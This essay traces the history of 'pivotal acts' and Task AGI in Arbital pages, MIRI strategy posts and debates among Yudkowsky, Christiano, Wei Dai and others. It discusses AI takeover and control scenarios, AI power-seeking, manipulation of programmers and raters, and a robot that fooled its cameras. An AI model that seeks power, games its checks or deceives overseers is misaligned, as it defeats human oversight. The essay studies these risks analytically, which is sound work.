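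Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that such leaps will soon come in AI research too, but denies that this is a reason for more pessimism. Snider considers it lucky that superhuman research ability has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. In Arbital's terms, AI has become very powerful at some kinds of thinking but still lacks other abilities that an agent needs to change the world by itself. The reader of the page on advanced agents had wanted Yudkowsky to take this uneven, intermediate stage more seriously.

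This is no longer fortunate if the same ability speeds up AI development much more than alignment. A commenter on Arbital's page about known algorithms had raised this possibility years earlier. People can test whether a change makes an AI more capable, but may have to rely on human judgement to tell whether it makes the AI easier to control. If so, a system that excels at whatever a computer can check will help most with making AI more capable. The commenter thought there was "a pretty good chance of working around" such problems, and doubted Yudkowsky's view that AI would not help with alignment at all.

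## Task AGI: a limited machine for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's main candidate for a limited but relevant AI was the Task AGI, his version of Bostrom's genie. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* requires that the machine be able to finish each order with limited effort and resources. Its users would order something pivotal, such as uploading fifty researchers, and could decide later what the far future should look like, whereas a Sovereign would have to decide that itself.

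A Task AGI would still be very hard to build. According to Arbital, choosing it over a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", though according to an early version of the page, even that reduction might be an illusion.

### Why a task might be easier

A Task AGI can ask its users what they meant, both before it starts and while it works, but this helps only if it detects that an order is ambiguous. Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates the difficulty in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* with a set of photographs in which the camouflaged tanks all appear on sunny days and the empty forests on cloudy ones. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "brighter pixels" all fit the photographs, and brightness is the simplest of the three. A machine that settles on the simplest explanation would have no reason to ask, so researchers would have to build one that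 looks for other explanations and checks which one the user intended.

A single task also needs less ability than running the future does, so developers could in principle stop improving the machine once it can do the job. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes two obstacles. First, more power helps with almost any goal, so the machine will tend to seek it, and developers would have to remove that tendency everywhere it arises. Second, a general AI's abilities don't come in separate parts, such as a handmade module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so developers can't simply weaken one of them.

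Another advantage is that tasks end. In Yudkowsky's standard example, the task is to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and the machine should have nothing left to do once they are. But a machine can almost always slightly increase the probability of success, for instance by painting everything that might possibly be a car. Telling it to stop at "good enough" doesn't solve this, because rewriting itself into a machine that tries as hard as possible might also count as good enough. Yudkowsky listed "mild optimization", in which an AI does a job reasonably well and then stops, as an open problem.

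Finally, a task should be simpler to describe than everything people value. To cure cancer, an AI would need to know that it must not kill the patients, but it would not need a complete theory of the good life. Even simple tasks can go wrong, though. In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano passed on a story from Chelsea Finn about a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. Christiano thought the story was a nice illustration, though not of the full difficulty.

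The machine could be made to avoid large effects of any kind, so that nobody has to list every bad side effect. Yudkowsky hoped that "big" would be easier to define than "bad". But he saw that a machine might satisfy the rule by freezing everything within reach, or by altering people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

This approach is also harder to apply to a pivotal act, the purpose of a Task AGI, than to painting cars, because a pivotal act has an enormous effect by definition. The machine would have to allow the one huge effect that its users want while keeping all the others small. Checking large effects with the users would help, but some consequences of a pivotal act will be too remote for the machine or its users to foresee.

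Yudkowsky advised people to think about Sovereigns first anyway. They could list every problem that a Sovereign raises and then check which ones become easier for a Task AGI. He feared that people who started with a Task AGI would dismiss problems too early.

### The least dangerous thinking

In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) gives a general reason for keeping the machine limited. He assumes that making the first AGI slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous. He concludes that its builders should use it for the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later.

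He ranks plans by the thinking they require from the AGI, so a plan with alarming physical steps can rank as safer than one without them. Designing self-replicating nanotechnology might mostly require thinking about molecules, even though it sounds like one of the most dangerous things a machine could build. To persuade every government to sign a treaty, a machine would have to be very good at predicting and influencing people, so by this measure the treaty could be the more dangerous plan, even though it sounds harmless.

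The same principle applies inside the machine. If a kind of thinking is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the machine should do it as rarely as possible. Yudkowsky's example is searching for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every field at once. Most routine operations would search within a single field. Programmers would be able to see the rare wider searches, and would have to permit each one and check the result.

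Keeping wide searches rare matters because small risks add up. If each wide search had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in disaster, a plan with 10,000 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of disaster, while a plan with 100 would have a 1 per cent chance.

However, nobody has figures like these or an agreed scale for the danger of a thought, so developers who follow the principle know what to minimize but not how to measure it. The principle also barely covers cost. A commenter on Arbital's page about limited AI argued that a safe AI does not solve the dilemma if it costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work, because only very good coordination would stop people from deploying the cheaper machine. The commenter wanted safe systems that could acquire resources, make things and influence politics nearly as well as any unsafe system built with the same technology.

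According to the reply, the definition of a relevant limited AI does depend on how quickly AI improves. If one project gets far ahead, it may need its slow and expensive machine to work only once. If many projects advance at a similar pace, a safe machine has to keep up with the others for years, and a minimal design becomes a handicap.

### Which acts suit a limited machine?

Uploading researchers fits the idea of a task fairly well, since the machine builds the scanner and the computers, and then its part is done. The hard part is specifying a brain simulation accurate enough that the uploaded person is not psychotic, which Arbital treats as a separate problem. Users could talk to an upload to see whether it seemed sane, but a conversation might not reveal a flaw that takes a thousand subjective years to matter. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* later preferred uploading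 to destroying the world's AI chips, and imagined thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers.

Preventing hostile superintelligences is harder to turn into a task. Yudkowsky wrote in his original list that this should ideally be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage, and a machine can't tell what is acceptable without knowing a good deal about what people value. Prevention also has no natural end. If a machine destroys every rival's computers, people can still buy new ones. Its users must either keep repeating the order or give the machine a standing order, which brings it closer to a Sovereign.

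Commenters on *Pivotal act intentions* similarly objected that the AI's owners would probably have to become the government, or win over the existing ones, to keep society from collapsing after the chips were destroyed. One commenter thought that an AGI able to do all this safely would be hardly any easier to build than a complete friendly AI. The objection is strong against shutting down AI projects by force but much weaker against uploading, which does not require anyone to govern the world.

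Nanotechnology is a means to either act. Its appeal is that it might give people great physical power through a machine that understands little except matter. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such a machine, which could be brilliant with material objects but could model minds only in approved, limited ways. Arbital compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. The restriction would reduce several dangers together:

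- The machine would be less able to manipulate its programmers.
- It would not create detailed simulations of people that might themselves be conscious and suffer, a danger that Yudkowsky calls "mindcrime".
- It would not reason about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it.
- It would find it somewhat harder to improve itself.

The genie in the early draft of the dilemma page was restricted a little further. It could not model agents at all, so it might fail to identify rival AI projects. Whether something is an AI project depends on what people are trying to do, and a hall of computers training a dangerous AI may look much the same as one forecasting the weather. The users could supply a list of addresses, but rivals might move or hide, which the genie could not anticipate. They could also order it to disable every large computing centre, which it could recognise by its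 physical features, but the shutdown would then no longer be gentle.

According to the draft, this genie probably could not make people smarter either, unless there was a way to do so without modelling minds. The ban on modelling agents thus ruled out both uses that would have made the genie pivotal, though it could still provide cures and food. The behaviorist genie is allowed a few crude models of people, which makes the upload possible again.

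Christiano thought the behaviorist genie was too improbable to deserve much attention. He would be shocked if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety. He also doubted that restricting how the AI thinks about people would make the problem much easier. If an AI were under control until it began to think about people, he would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble some other way.

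Years later, Yudkowsky still thought the best chance, though not a good one, was an AGI that thought only about nanotechnology and one use for it, with an alarm that would go off if it started thinking about minds. A reader objected that people may not be able to design the technology needed for a pivotal act without thinking about minds. Current AI makes the plan look harder still, because the leading models learn largely from human writing and so learn to model people long before they can design molecular machines.

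### Who gives the orders

The main drawback of a machine that obeys its users is moral hazard, the temptation to misuse it. Users of a Task AGI face this temptation every time they give it an order, while programmers of a Sovereign face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, considered this a reason to want an eventual Sovereign guided by something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He did not want the first AGI to be a Sovereign, because the safety problems were far harder. The Task AGI was therefore meant to be a temporary stage, and its users would have to resist temptation for as long as it lasted.

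Yudkowsky points out that overseers, the usual safeguard against misuse by the programmers, face temptation too and may be less trustworthy than the programmers. He suggests that both groups should have to agree before the machine carries out a task. This requirement must hold in practice as well as formally. If the overseers could redevelop the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would last only about a month.

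If each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good task, at least one will block it 19 per cent of the time, which could be fatal if a rival is six months behind. The groups also may not act independently, since they could agree to share the gains. A double veto does not help people outside both groups, and Yudkowsky's page describes no role for them in the decision.

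### Would predicting the orders be as safe?

The longest discussion under the Task AGI page concerns whether users need to give orders at all. Christiano had proposed "act-based agents", which, in his account on Arbital, take the action that their user would approve of, tell them to take, or prefer them to take. Like a genie, such an agent serves people's short-term wishes and leaves long-term planning to them, but it can predict their instructions instead of waiting for them.

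Christiano thought that waiting would put a genie at a great disadvantage. People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, and to decide well they would need advice from other AI systems, which would also need human decisions. If each decision required three consultations, each consultation required another human decision, and this continued for five layers, a single decision at the top would depend on 363 others. A machine that correctly predicted 99 out of 100 of those decisions would leave people about four to make.

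Yudkowsky at first defended a different comparison. He thought that a cautious genie, which describes its plans and lets people check them, would plausibly be much easier to build safely than a Sovereign that decides everything for itself. He also allowed that the Sovereign might be only 1 per cent harder, if nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. Christiano replied that he was comparing the genie with an agent that predicts the same orders, and he made the comparison exact with a construction he called the pseudo-genie:

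1. Take any genie that behaves safely when people are involved.
2. Whenever it would consult a person, let it do so only with a small probability.
3. The rest of the time, have it predict the person's response and act as if it had received that response.

His weak claim was that this machine will fail catastrophically only if it predicts something inaccurately or the real genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside the case where the AI believes it is in a simulation in which an enemy is about to replace the user.

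The strong claim matters because no predictor is perfect. Christiano argued that most errors would be harmless, since even a very poor model of people is enough to guess that they don't want to die. On Arbital he compared good behaviour to a point in the middle of a massive crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it will gradually move towards the middle.

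Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really expected the pseudo-genie to predict instructions that led to the user's death. Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" He thought early genies would make mistakes about people that no person would make. With later ones, he worried that the prediction might be correct, because powerful optimization could find a lethal proposal that the user would approve by mistake.

This second worry is serious, but it also applies to the real genie, because asking the user doesn't protect against a lethal proposal that the user would approve by mistake. Christiano's weak claim already allows for this case, so the objection counts against the pseudo-genie only if replacing the person with a prediction creates new proposals of this kind.

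On 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, with conditions. One condition was that the person must respond the same way despite not having seen the previous 99 questions, which the machine had answered for them. Another was that the machine's proposals must not change in ways that create new opportunities to manipulate the user. He also expected the conversion to fail in practice, because most genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

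He had more doubts about the strong claim, because an error can be obvious to a person and reasonable for a machine. In his example, a person can see into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls, and the person is appalled. The barrels represent questions of value or philosophy where earlier answers don't settle the next one. Yudkowsky thought such cases were the reason to keep people involved.

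Yudkowsky was also concerned about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would make a vital remark in one round out of 100. A machine that always predicts the most likely response will leave it out every time and still be right in 99 per cent of rounds. If the rounds are independent, the real person has a 63 per cent chance of making the remark at least once in 100 rounds. The machine could avoid this failure by choosing responses at random in proportion to their probability, but it might then make the remark at the wrong moment.

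He also imagined a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. Christiano's design has some protection against this, because the machine sometimes consults a real person. If it does so in one round out of 100, the chance of 1,000 rounds passing without a real consultation is about 1 in 23,000. But this protection depends on Yudkowsky's first condition, because a person who joins after hundreds of simulated exchanges may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

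By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that, given a safe genie and really accurate predictions of its users, people could probably remove most of the human involvement. They still disagreed about whether the predictions would be accurate enough and how bad the errors would be. Yudkowsky compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle that one faulty seal can destroy. He suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor flaws add up to certain death. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

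That difference was clearest in a later discussion of the pink cars. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work directly on problems such as side effects and mild optimization. Christiano wanted to turn almost all of them into learning problems. A machine would learn to avoid large side effects, for example, because people reject plans that have them. Researchers would then find out empirically which problems were hard to learn. Ryan Carey, another commenter, cautioned that actions close to what people normally do may well be safe, but a machine that searches for the best-scoring action can end up far from anything people have done, where its model of them is least reliable.

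Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches, but he doubted that tests could settle the question in time. A simple system might appear to learn a concept perfectly because its tests resembled its training, so its success would reveal little about how a much more powerful system would behave in new situations. AI developers have since largely taken Christiano's route, training their models on human judgements of the models' behaviour. The models usually follow instructions sensibly, which is some evidence that ordinary human wishes are easier to learn than Yudkowsky expected. It is much weaker evidence about a pivotal act, which has no past examples to learn from and perhaps allows no second attempt.

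## How the vocabulary entered MIRI's published strategy

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about Task AGI in comment threads that few people read. MIRI's donors were more likely to learn about its strategy from its yearly fundraising posts. Two of those posts describe a limited AI that people would use to get the world out of danger, but neither uses the word "pivotal".

### The optimistic scenario of 2016

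MIRI (2016) outlined what its more optimistic scenarios often looked like, in four stages without dates:

- In the short term, a research community works out what the problems are and produces formal tools for them, while AI researchers move towards a minimal agreement on good practice.
- In the medium term, people get a clearer idea of what smarter-than-human AI will look like, and researchers cooperate more closely to discourage a race.
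- In the long term, "AI-empowered projects" avert major AI mishaps. They need to solve only a weak version of the alignment problem, for limited systems "just capable enough to serve as useful levers" against accidents and misuse.
- In the very long term, people solve the full problem for highly autonomous systems, and take their time before locking in any design.

The last two stages follow the same order as Arbital's plan, with a limited machine first and an autonomous one much later. But the only source MIRI named for the stage involving an AI-empowered project was a 2015 work by Daniel Dewey, which it credited with the idea. The levers also don't need to have as large an effect as a pivotal event. A machine that prevented one serious accident would fit the 2016 description, even if it barely changed the odds of a good future.

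MIRI called all this a vague sketch, and gave priority to research that would also be useful if things went less well.

### Backwards from a good future

The next year's fundraiser included a more demanding account under the heading "Strategic background". MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to occur, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do today.

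The chain begins with a long-run future that is good for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes. MIRI concluded that humanity first needs a stable period in which people could improve their judgement and solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AI. The acute risk period has to end before this stable period can begin, because while AGI may well cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond in a hurry, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to turn out terribly.

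In MIRI's strategy, ending the acute risk period requires a risk-mitigating technology. MIRI believed that several future technologies might work, but that AGI would arrive before any of them and was the most likely way to develop one in time. Task-directed AGI systems would automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", which would require building a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the capabilities needed for those tasks.

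Two things would explain such a success. The project is well run and has a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety, and its developers understand how their system works internally. They can say which problem each part is working on and how the parts interact, they can state and check every assumption behind their case for the system's safety, and they change the system only in ways that keep it understandable. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose builders can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes. It expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards without years of delay, so the chain ends with leading researchers steering early towards designs that are easy to understand.

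MIRI's own research came in at that last step. It invites some suspicion when the reasoning in a fundraising appeal leads to the fundraiser's own work, but a research group that chose its work by this method would end up with the same reasoning.

The biggest change from the 2016 scenario is that the later one relies on a single project being far enough ahead to be careful, rather than on a community cooperating to avoid a race. MIRI did not say what kind of project this would be, and thought that anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration might develop AGI.

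Choosing the likeliest route at every step gives a plausible story, but the whole story can still be improbable, even among good futures. If each of six successive steps covers 80 per cent of the good futures that the previous steps left, for example, the complete chain covers only 26 per cent of all good futures. MIRI called its own chain the "mainline" success scenario, and acknowledged in a footnote that other paths, which it did not name, were likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

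### Which links came from Arbital

MIRI did not match its chain to Arbital's pages, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Link in the 2017 chain | Nearest Arbital concept | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Good long-run outcomes | A win in the value achievement dilemma | Same idea |
| Stable period | The uploads' unhurried research | Partial, and Arbital has no name for it |
| End of the acute risk period | A good pivotal event, especially preventing hostile superintelligences | Narrower |
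| Risk-mitigating technology | Nanotechnology, in the list of pivotal events | Partial |
| Task-directed AGI | Task AGI | Same term |
| Minimal aligned AGI | The minimality principle and relevant limited AI | Same idea, new name |
| Adequate project with a lead | Moral hazards, and the extra time that alignment takes | Partial |
| Understanding of the system | Known-algorithm agent | Partial, since MIRI allows any change that developers can still explain |
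| Alignment-conducive designs | None | From MIRI's technical research |

The clearest borrowing from Arbital in MIRI's strategy post is the term "task-directed AGI". The word "pivotal" does not appear in the post or its footnotes, so the post is not evidence that MIRI adopted pivotal acts by name. It does describe one decisive intervention with a limited AI, but the idea differs somewhat from Arbital's. MIRI's chain of reasoning starts with ending the acute risk period. Arbital's list of pivotal acts includes uploading fifty researchers, which would not end that period because rival projects would continue.

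The wording of the 2017 post has also changed since publication. A reader named Issa Rice quoted its promise of criteria for "strategically adequate" projects, but the current version reads "operationally adequate". Confirming the original vocabulary would require an early copy.

Better evidence of a connection comes from people's memories. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a commenter, jessicata, recalled conversations at MIRI about possible pivotal acts, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. When jessicata suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, the answer was that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". This answer closely matches Arbital's list, which counts a billion dollars from the stock market as not pivotal, and uses the same metaphor. Another commenter believed that MIRI deliberately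 switched from designing a sovereign AI to designing a minimal one for science and engineering around 2016, but was not confident of the date. In that commenter's account, the minimal AI would stabilize the world, and a team, probably of uploads, would then solve the rest.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas shaped MIRI's strategy, but little evidence that they did so through his Arbital pages. His colleagues could have picked up the same vocabulary by talking to him.

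### A forecast, and a missing "-ly"

Rob Bensinger of MIRI found that readers were getting the post wrong in two ways, and corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*.

The numbered chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, though at least two people had mistaken it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI was trying to reduce its own confusion about the last link so that AGI developers could choose better designs, and was not trying to build AGI itself.

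The difference is easy to miss, because a forecast that assumes success can feature an event that the forecaster considers unlikely. Suppose an adequate project has a 5 per cent chance of existing and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if it does, while the world has a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome without one. About three-quarters of good futures would then involve the project, even though it would probably never exist. That share also doesn't show where effort would do the most good. Raising the project's chance of existing from 5 to 7 per cent adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a good future, while raising the world's chance without it from 1 to 3 per cent adds 1.9.

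At least two other people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", or thought MIRI was offering weak systems as a substitute for careful safety work. Bensinger answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to the bare minimum. A good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

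His reason for minimality was that each extra capability adds difficulty and points of failure. If developers had an independent 95 per cent chance of aligning each capability, they would align all of them 60 per cent of the time with ten capabilities and 36 per cent with twenty. At 80 per cent each, they would align all ten only 11 per cent of the time. Minimality therefore helps competent developers a good deal, but careless ones would probably still fail.

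A reader asked whether developers of a system with one unsolved problem, expected to appear only at a certain scale, could run it well below that scale. The reply was that anyone who had to rely heavily on this with a first AGI was probably "in a really bad state", and that the system should not search for unwanted solutions at all, rather than search and fail because it lacks hardware.

Another reader doubted that a minimal AGI is possible. The reader argued that there is no such thing as a minimal arithmetician, because an adding machine can be perfect if its builder understands arithmetic and will otherwise be hopeless. If general intelligence has a similarly simple and efficient algorithm, the first AGI might "start at the top". Developers following the advice to build the least capable machine that can do the job would then have few options.

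### What an adequate project would look like

MIRI listed seven requirements for the project in its chain:

- strong operational security, so that nobody steals its work
- research closure, meaning that it keeps dangerous results to itself
- trustworthy command
- a commitment to the common good
- a security mindset
- sufficient resources
- heavy emphasis on alignment work

It did not believe that any existing project met them all, and it promised to say more.

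Rice later asked what had become of that promise. Bensinger apologized for forgetting to reply and explained the two requirements he thought most obscure. "Trustworthy command" meant, among other things, that everyone in the chain of command understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. It also meant that non-technical leaders cannot interfere and will not object if the technical leaders have to delete the code or abandon the project. "Commitment to the common good" covered the welfare of people alive now and the enormous goods of the far future. It also required the humility not to act on every idea that sounds good.

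The rule about command protects a decision to stop, but it does not establish who could stop the technical leaders from going ahead. Yudkowsky tried to address that danger in his page on moral hazards by requiring programmers and overseers to agree.

Bensinger said MIRI had been silent because some of the topics were sensitive and it had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. He didn't expect it to publish anything substantial in the following six months.

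Yudkowsky had drafted a longer account in 2017, which is the fullest description of the project that was supposed to use MIRI's research. It came out on 30 May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), almost unedited and with reminders of its age. In the comments, Bensinger explained that staff had tried several times to revise it to their satisfaction before he proposed releasing the draft as it was. MIRI had become less sure of the best path and thought that "existential wins" were likelier if people talked more candidly. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to share their views, because they felt that their past efforts had failed and had stopped focusing on their own alignment research.

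### One step, two steps or three

Rice had further questions about the chain. He wanted to know which other technologies might end the acute risk period, and guessed at brain emulation and intelligence enhancement. He also could not tell how "minimal aligned AGI" related to Task AGI. As he understood it, MIRI had once had a one-step view, which was to build a Sovereign. It had then moved to a two-step view, with a Task AGI first. If people were now supposed to build a minimal aligned AGI that would build a Task AGI, which would perform a "pivotal task" or help to build the Sovereign, there were three steps. He asked why three was the right number, and not two or four. In his view MIRI had not even explained the first change, a complaint that Wei Dai had made before him. (The word "pivotal" here is Rice's, so some outside readers were already supplying it.)

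"Task-directed" and "minimal" most likely refer to the same machine, so the third step probably doesn't exist. "Task-directed" describes how a machine receives instructions and "minimal" describes how much it can do, and no step in the chain has one machine building the other.

The change from one step to two matters more, and MIRI explained it most clearly in the 2022 comments on Yudkowsky's draft. A reader had assumed that MIRI's strategy still centred on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Bensinger expected humanity to build something like CEV eventually, during the stable period. He thought humanity first had to use a "limited task AGI" to avoid killing itself, and that almost all of the field's attention should go to that first step.

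The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the task would be easier. She thought "the utility function of a given agent" was a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" was not, because the meaning of "undesirable" is very complex. Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and people knew what it was, nobody would need coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He said the machine would have to work out what people want in situations far outside its training, where it could fool the people rating its answers. He judged this much harder than training a system to accept correction.

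Bensinger then dropped the claim that the task was strictly easier and argued that time was too short for CEV. In his view, someone has to keep others from destroying the world within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. He did not think anyone could get CEV working that fast, and he argued that a rushed version that was 95 per cent correct would carry a far greater risk of vast suffering than an equally correct limited machine.

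This is a substantive answer to Rice whichever problem is harder in principle, but it depends on the deadline. Kosoy imagined researchers making a lot of progress on alignment before anyone knew how to build AGI, which would leave much less of the work for those few months.

### The Pivotal Tool

The vocabulary spread outside MIRI partly through a typology that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2019. Wei Dai had noticed that researchers who said they were working on "safe" AI often had different futures in mind, and described five "success stories" so that people could say which one their work was for. One of them was the Pivotal Tool, an oracle or Task AGI that performs "a pivotal but limited act" and then waits for instructions. The post linked to Arbital's page on pivotal acts, as a commenter's question shows, so its use of Arbital's vocabulary is documented.

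Wei Dai compared the stories on several measures. He rated a Pivotal Tool, which has little autonomy, as easier to make safe than a Sovereign that takes over the world. A Pivotal Tool needs a large lead over competing AIs but no strong global coordination, and it can give up some performance for safety. A "Corrigible Contender", which serves its users' short-term wishes and competes with other AIs as an equal, needs no lead but cannot give up that performance. The comparison sets out the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano more clearly than their own exchange did, because it shows how much depends on whether one project is far ahead.

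Wei Dai also gave the Pivotal Tool a high "reliance on human safety", meaning that the outcome depends on the users' values and judgement remaining sound. The AI researcher David Krueger disagreed. He imagined highly competent, safety-conscious developers ordering the tool to give them the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible. Another reader objected, quoting Arbital's warning about moral hazard. The reply to Krueger, which seems right, was that careful users make failure less likely, but the plan still depends on them just as much.

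One commenter took Arbital's examples to be teaching devices and knew of no one whose research agenda included a pivotal act. Wei Dai thought that Yudkowsky, at least, would seriously consider carrying out the examples. But Wei Dai was not convinced that shutting down rival projects would make the world much safer, because the people who did it would hold a very powerful, obedient AI that governments would want to seize, and their unilateral action would have destabilized world politics.

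### Wei Dai's case against building it

The 2025 post returned to an older argument. Wei Dai had opposed the plan to build a world-altering friendly AI since 2004, and now argued that people could have known it was a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. There were five objections:

- MIRI was relying on its own controversial theory of what morality is.
- A small team could not find every hidden safety problem in time. If it was cautious it would never launch, which made the plan pointless, and if it did launch it was reckless.
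- Success would put world-altering power in the hands of a small group.
- Most people would not have trusted such a group if they had known about it.
- The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

Some readers denied that there had been such a plan. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who had spent a lot of time with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a strategy of doing technical research, building up a field and improving the thinking of important decision-makers. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was about to build a very powerful AI anyway to use it for something like uploading. After the discussion, Wei Dai changed the post's description of an AI that would "take over the world" to "world-altering".

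For the early years, the evidence supports Wei Dai. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky says that the institute's mission is to build a friendly AI, because "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The evidence from 2013 is more mixed. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, one of MIRI's leaders said it had turned to technical research partly because nobody else would do it and partly in the hope that it would produce strategic insights. Neither reason requires MIRI to build anything. The 2017 chain describes somebody else's project, and Wei Dai conceded that the main target was the earlier plan for a Sovereign.

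The researcher Steven Byrnes argued the other side in a comment he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He thought that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions might have sped up the race, but that MIRI's attempt to build an AI probably had not, since DeepMind's founders were unlikely to have seen MIRI as a competitor. He argued that the remaining objections apply to any group that builds superintelligence, including an international laboratory. Such objections do not refute the claim that every other plan is worse.

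Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who would then work on the problem. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses had done more for dangerous AI than for safe AI, so more of them would probably bring the same outcome sooner.

Byrnes's point about comparison also weakens the claim that the only choice is between pointless and reckless. A team only 60 per cent sure that its AI was safe would do better to launch it than wait for a rival's AI with a 10 per cent chance of being safe. But both figures would be the team's own estimates, and Wei Dai warned that people tend to think themselves careful and others reckless. If the team's AI really had a 5 per cent chance of being safe, launching it would make things worse.

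The exchange most relevant to MIRI's published strategy was about how well a team could check its work. One researcher, who by Wei Dai's account had spent years working towards a Task AGI, would want to go ahead if the team had a real solution, had checked everything several times and had found a sane way to handle governance. Wei Dai replied that experts in cryptography have published proofs that certain systems were secure, and the whole research community has had good reasons to look for flaws. Even so, someone has found years later that a proof assumed too little about what an attacker could do. He argued that a small team in a hurry would have much weaker checks on a much harder problem. The researcher thought this argument proved too much, because careful experts do build systems that are probably secure.

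Wei Dai would have been more comfortable with thousands of researchers examining the design over years, but MIRI's criteria for an adequate project require closed research. They also require developers to state and check all their assumptions. Secrecy may be necessary if publishing the design would let a careless rival copy it, but it also means that developers will mostly be checking their own assumptions.

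Wei Dai's main objection to the later Task AGI plan was that nobody had proposed a good task, since companies would soon replace any GPUs that an AI destroyed. Wei Dai added that Yudkowsky actually had a different, secret task in mind, but Wei Dai thought it had similar problems.

Habryka thought that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, namely an international ban on advanced AI. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and hoped for an agreement between the world's major governments. Such a ban would avoid several of Wei Dai's objections, since it needs neither a new theory of morality nor a small team with the power to launch an AI. It would also end the acute risk period without a task-directed AGI. If the 2017 post allowed for this route at all, it did so only in its footnote about less likely paths.

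## The redefinition of 2021 and the dispute of 2022

Most people who use the term "pivotal act" seem to have first met it in a Discord conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, moderated by Nate Soares. MIRI published the transcripts in November 2021. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon remembers hearing people discuss the term only from 2020 onwards, and says it spread rapidly once the transcripts came out. Three years later, the first transcript was still at the top of LessWrong's list of posts on the subject.

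### Melting all the GPUs

Ngo began by explaining that he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work at some point. Yudkowsky replied that he expected, in the best case, that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it became possible. Within that period, one of them would have to use its AGI to stop everyone else from destroying the world. He thought this would require an AGI because he knew of nothing people could do without one that would be enough.

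Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines and release them into the open air to melt all the world's GPUs and nothing else. He did not recommend doing this, but he thought a real pivotal act would have to be about as powerful and about as far outside what was politically acceptable. He had an easier act in mind but did not disclose it. Because he did not intend to carry out the GPU example, he could reassure anyone who was outraged by it.

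A reader asked why such nanomachines would be harder to align than a self-driving car. The answer was that people would have to align the AI that designs the nanomachines, and that AI is far more capable than the machines.

Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than the nanotechnology plan, which needed only engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo's idea has the same purpose as Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers, but the uploads are people, so nobody has to trust the AI's own thinking about alignment.

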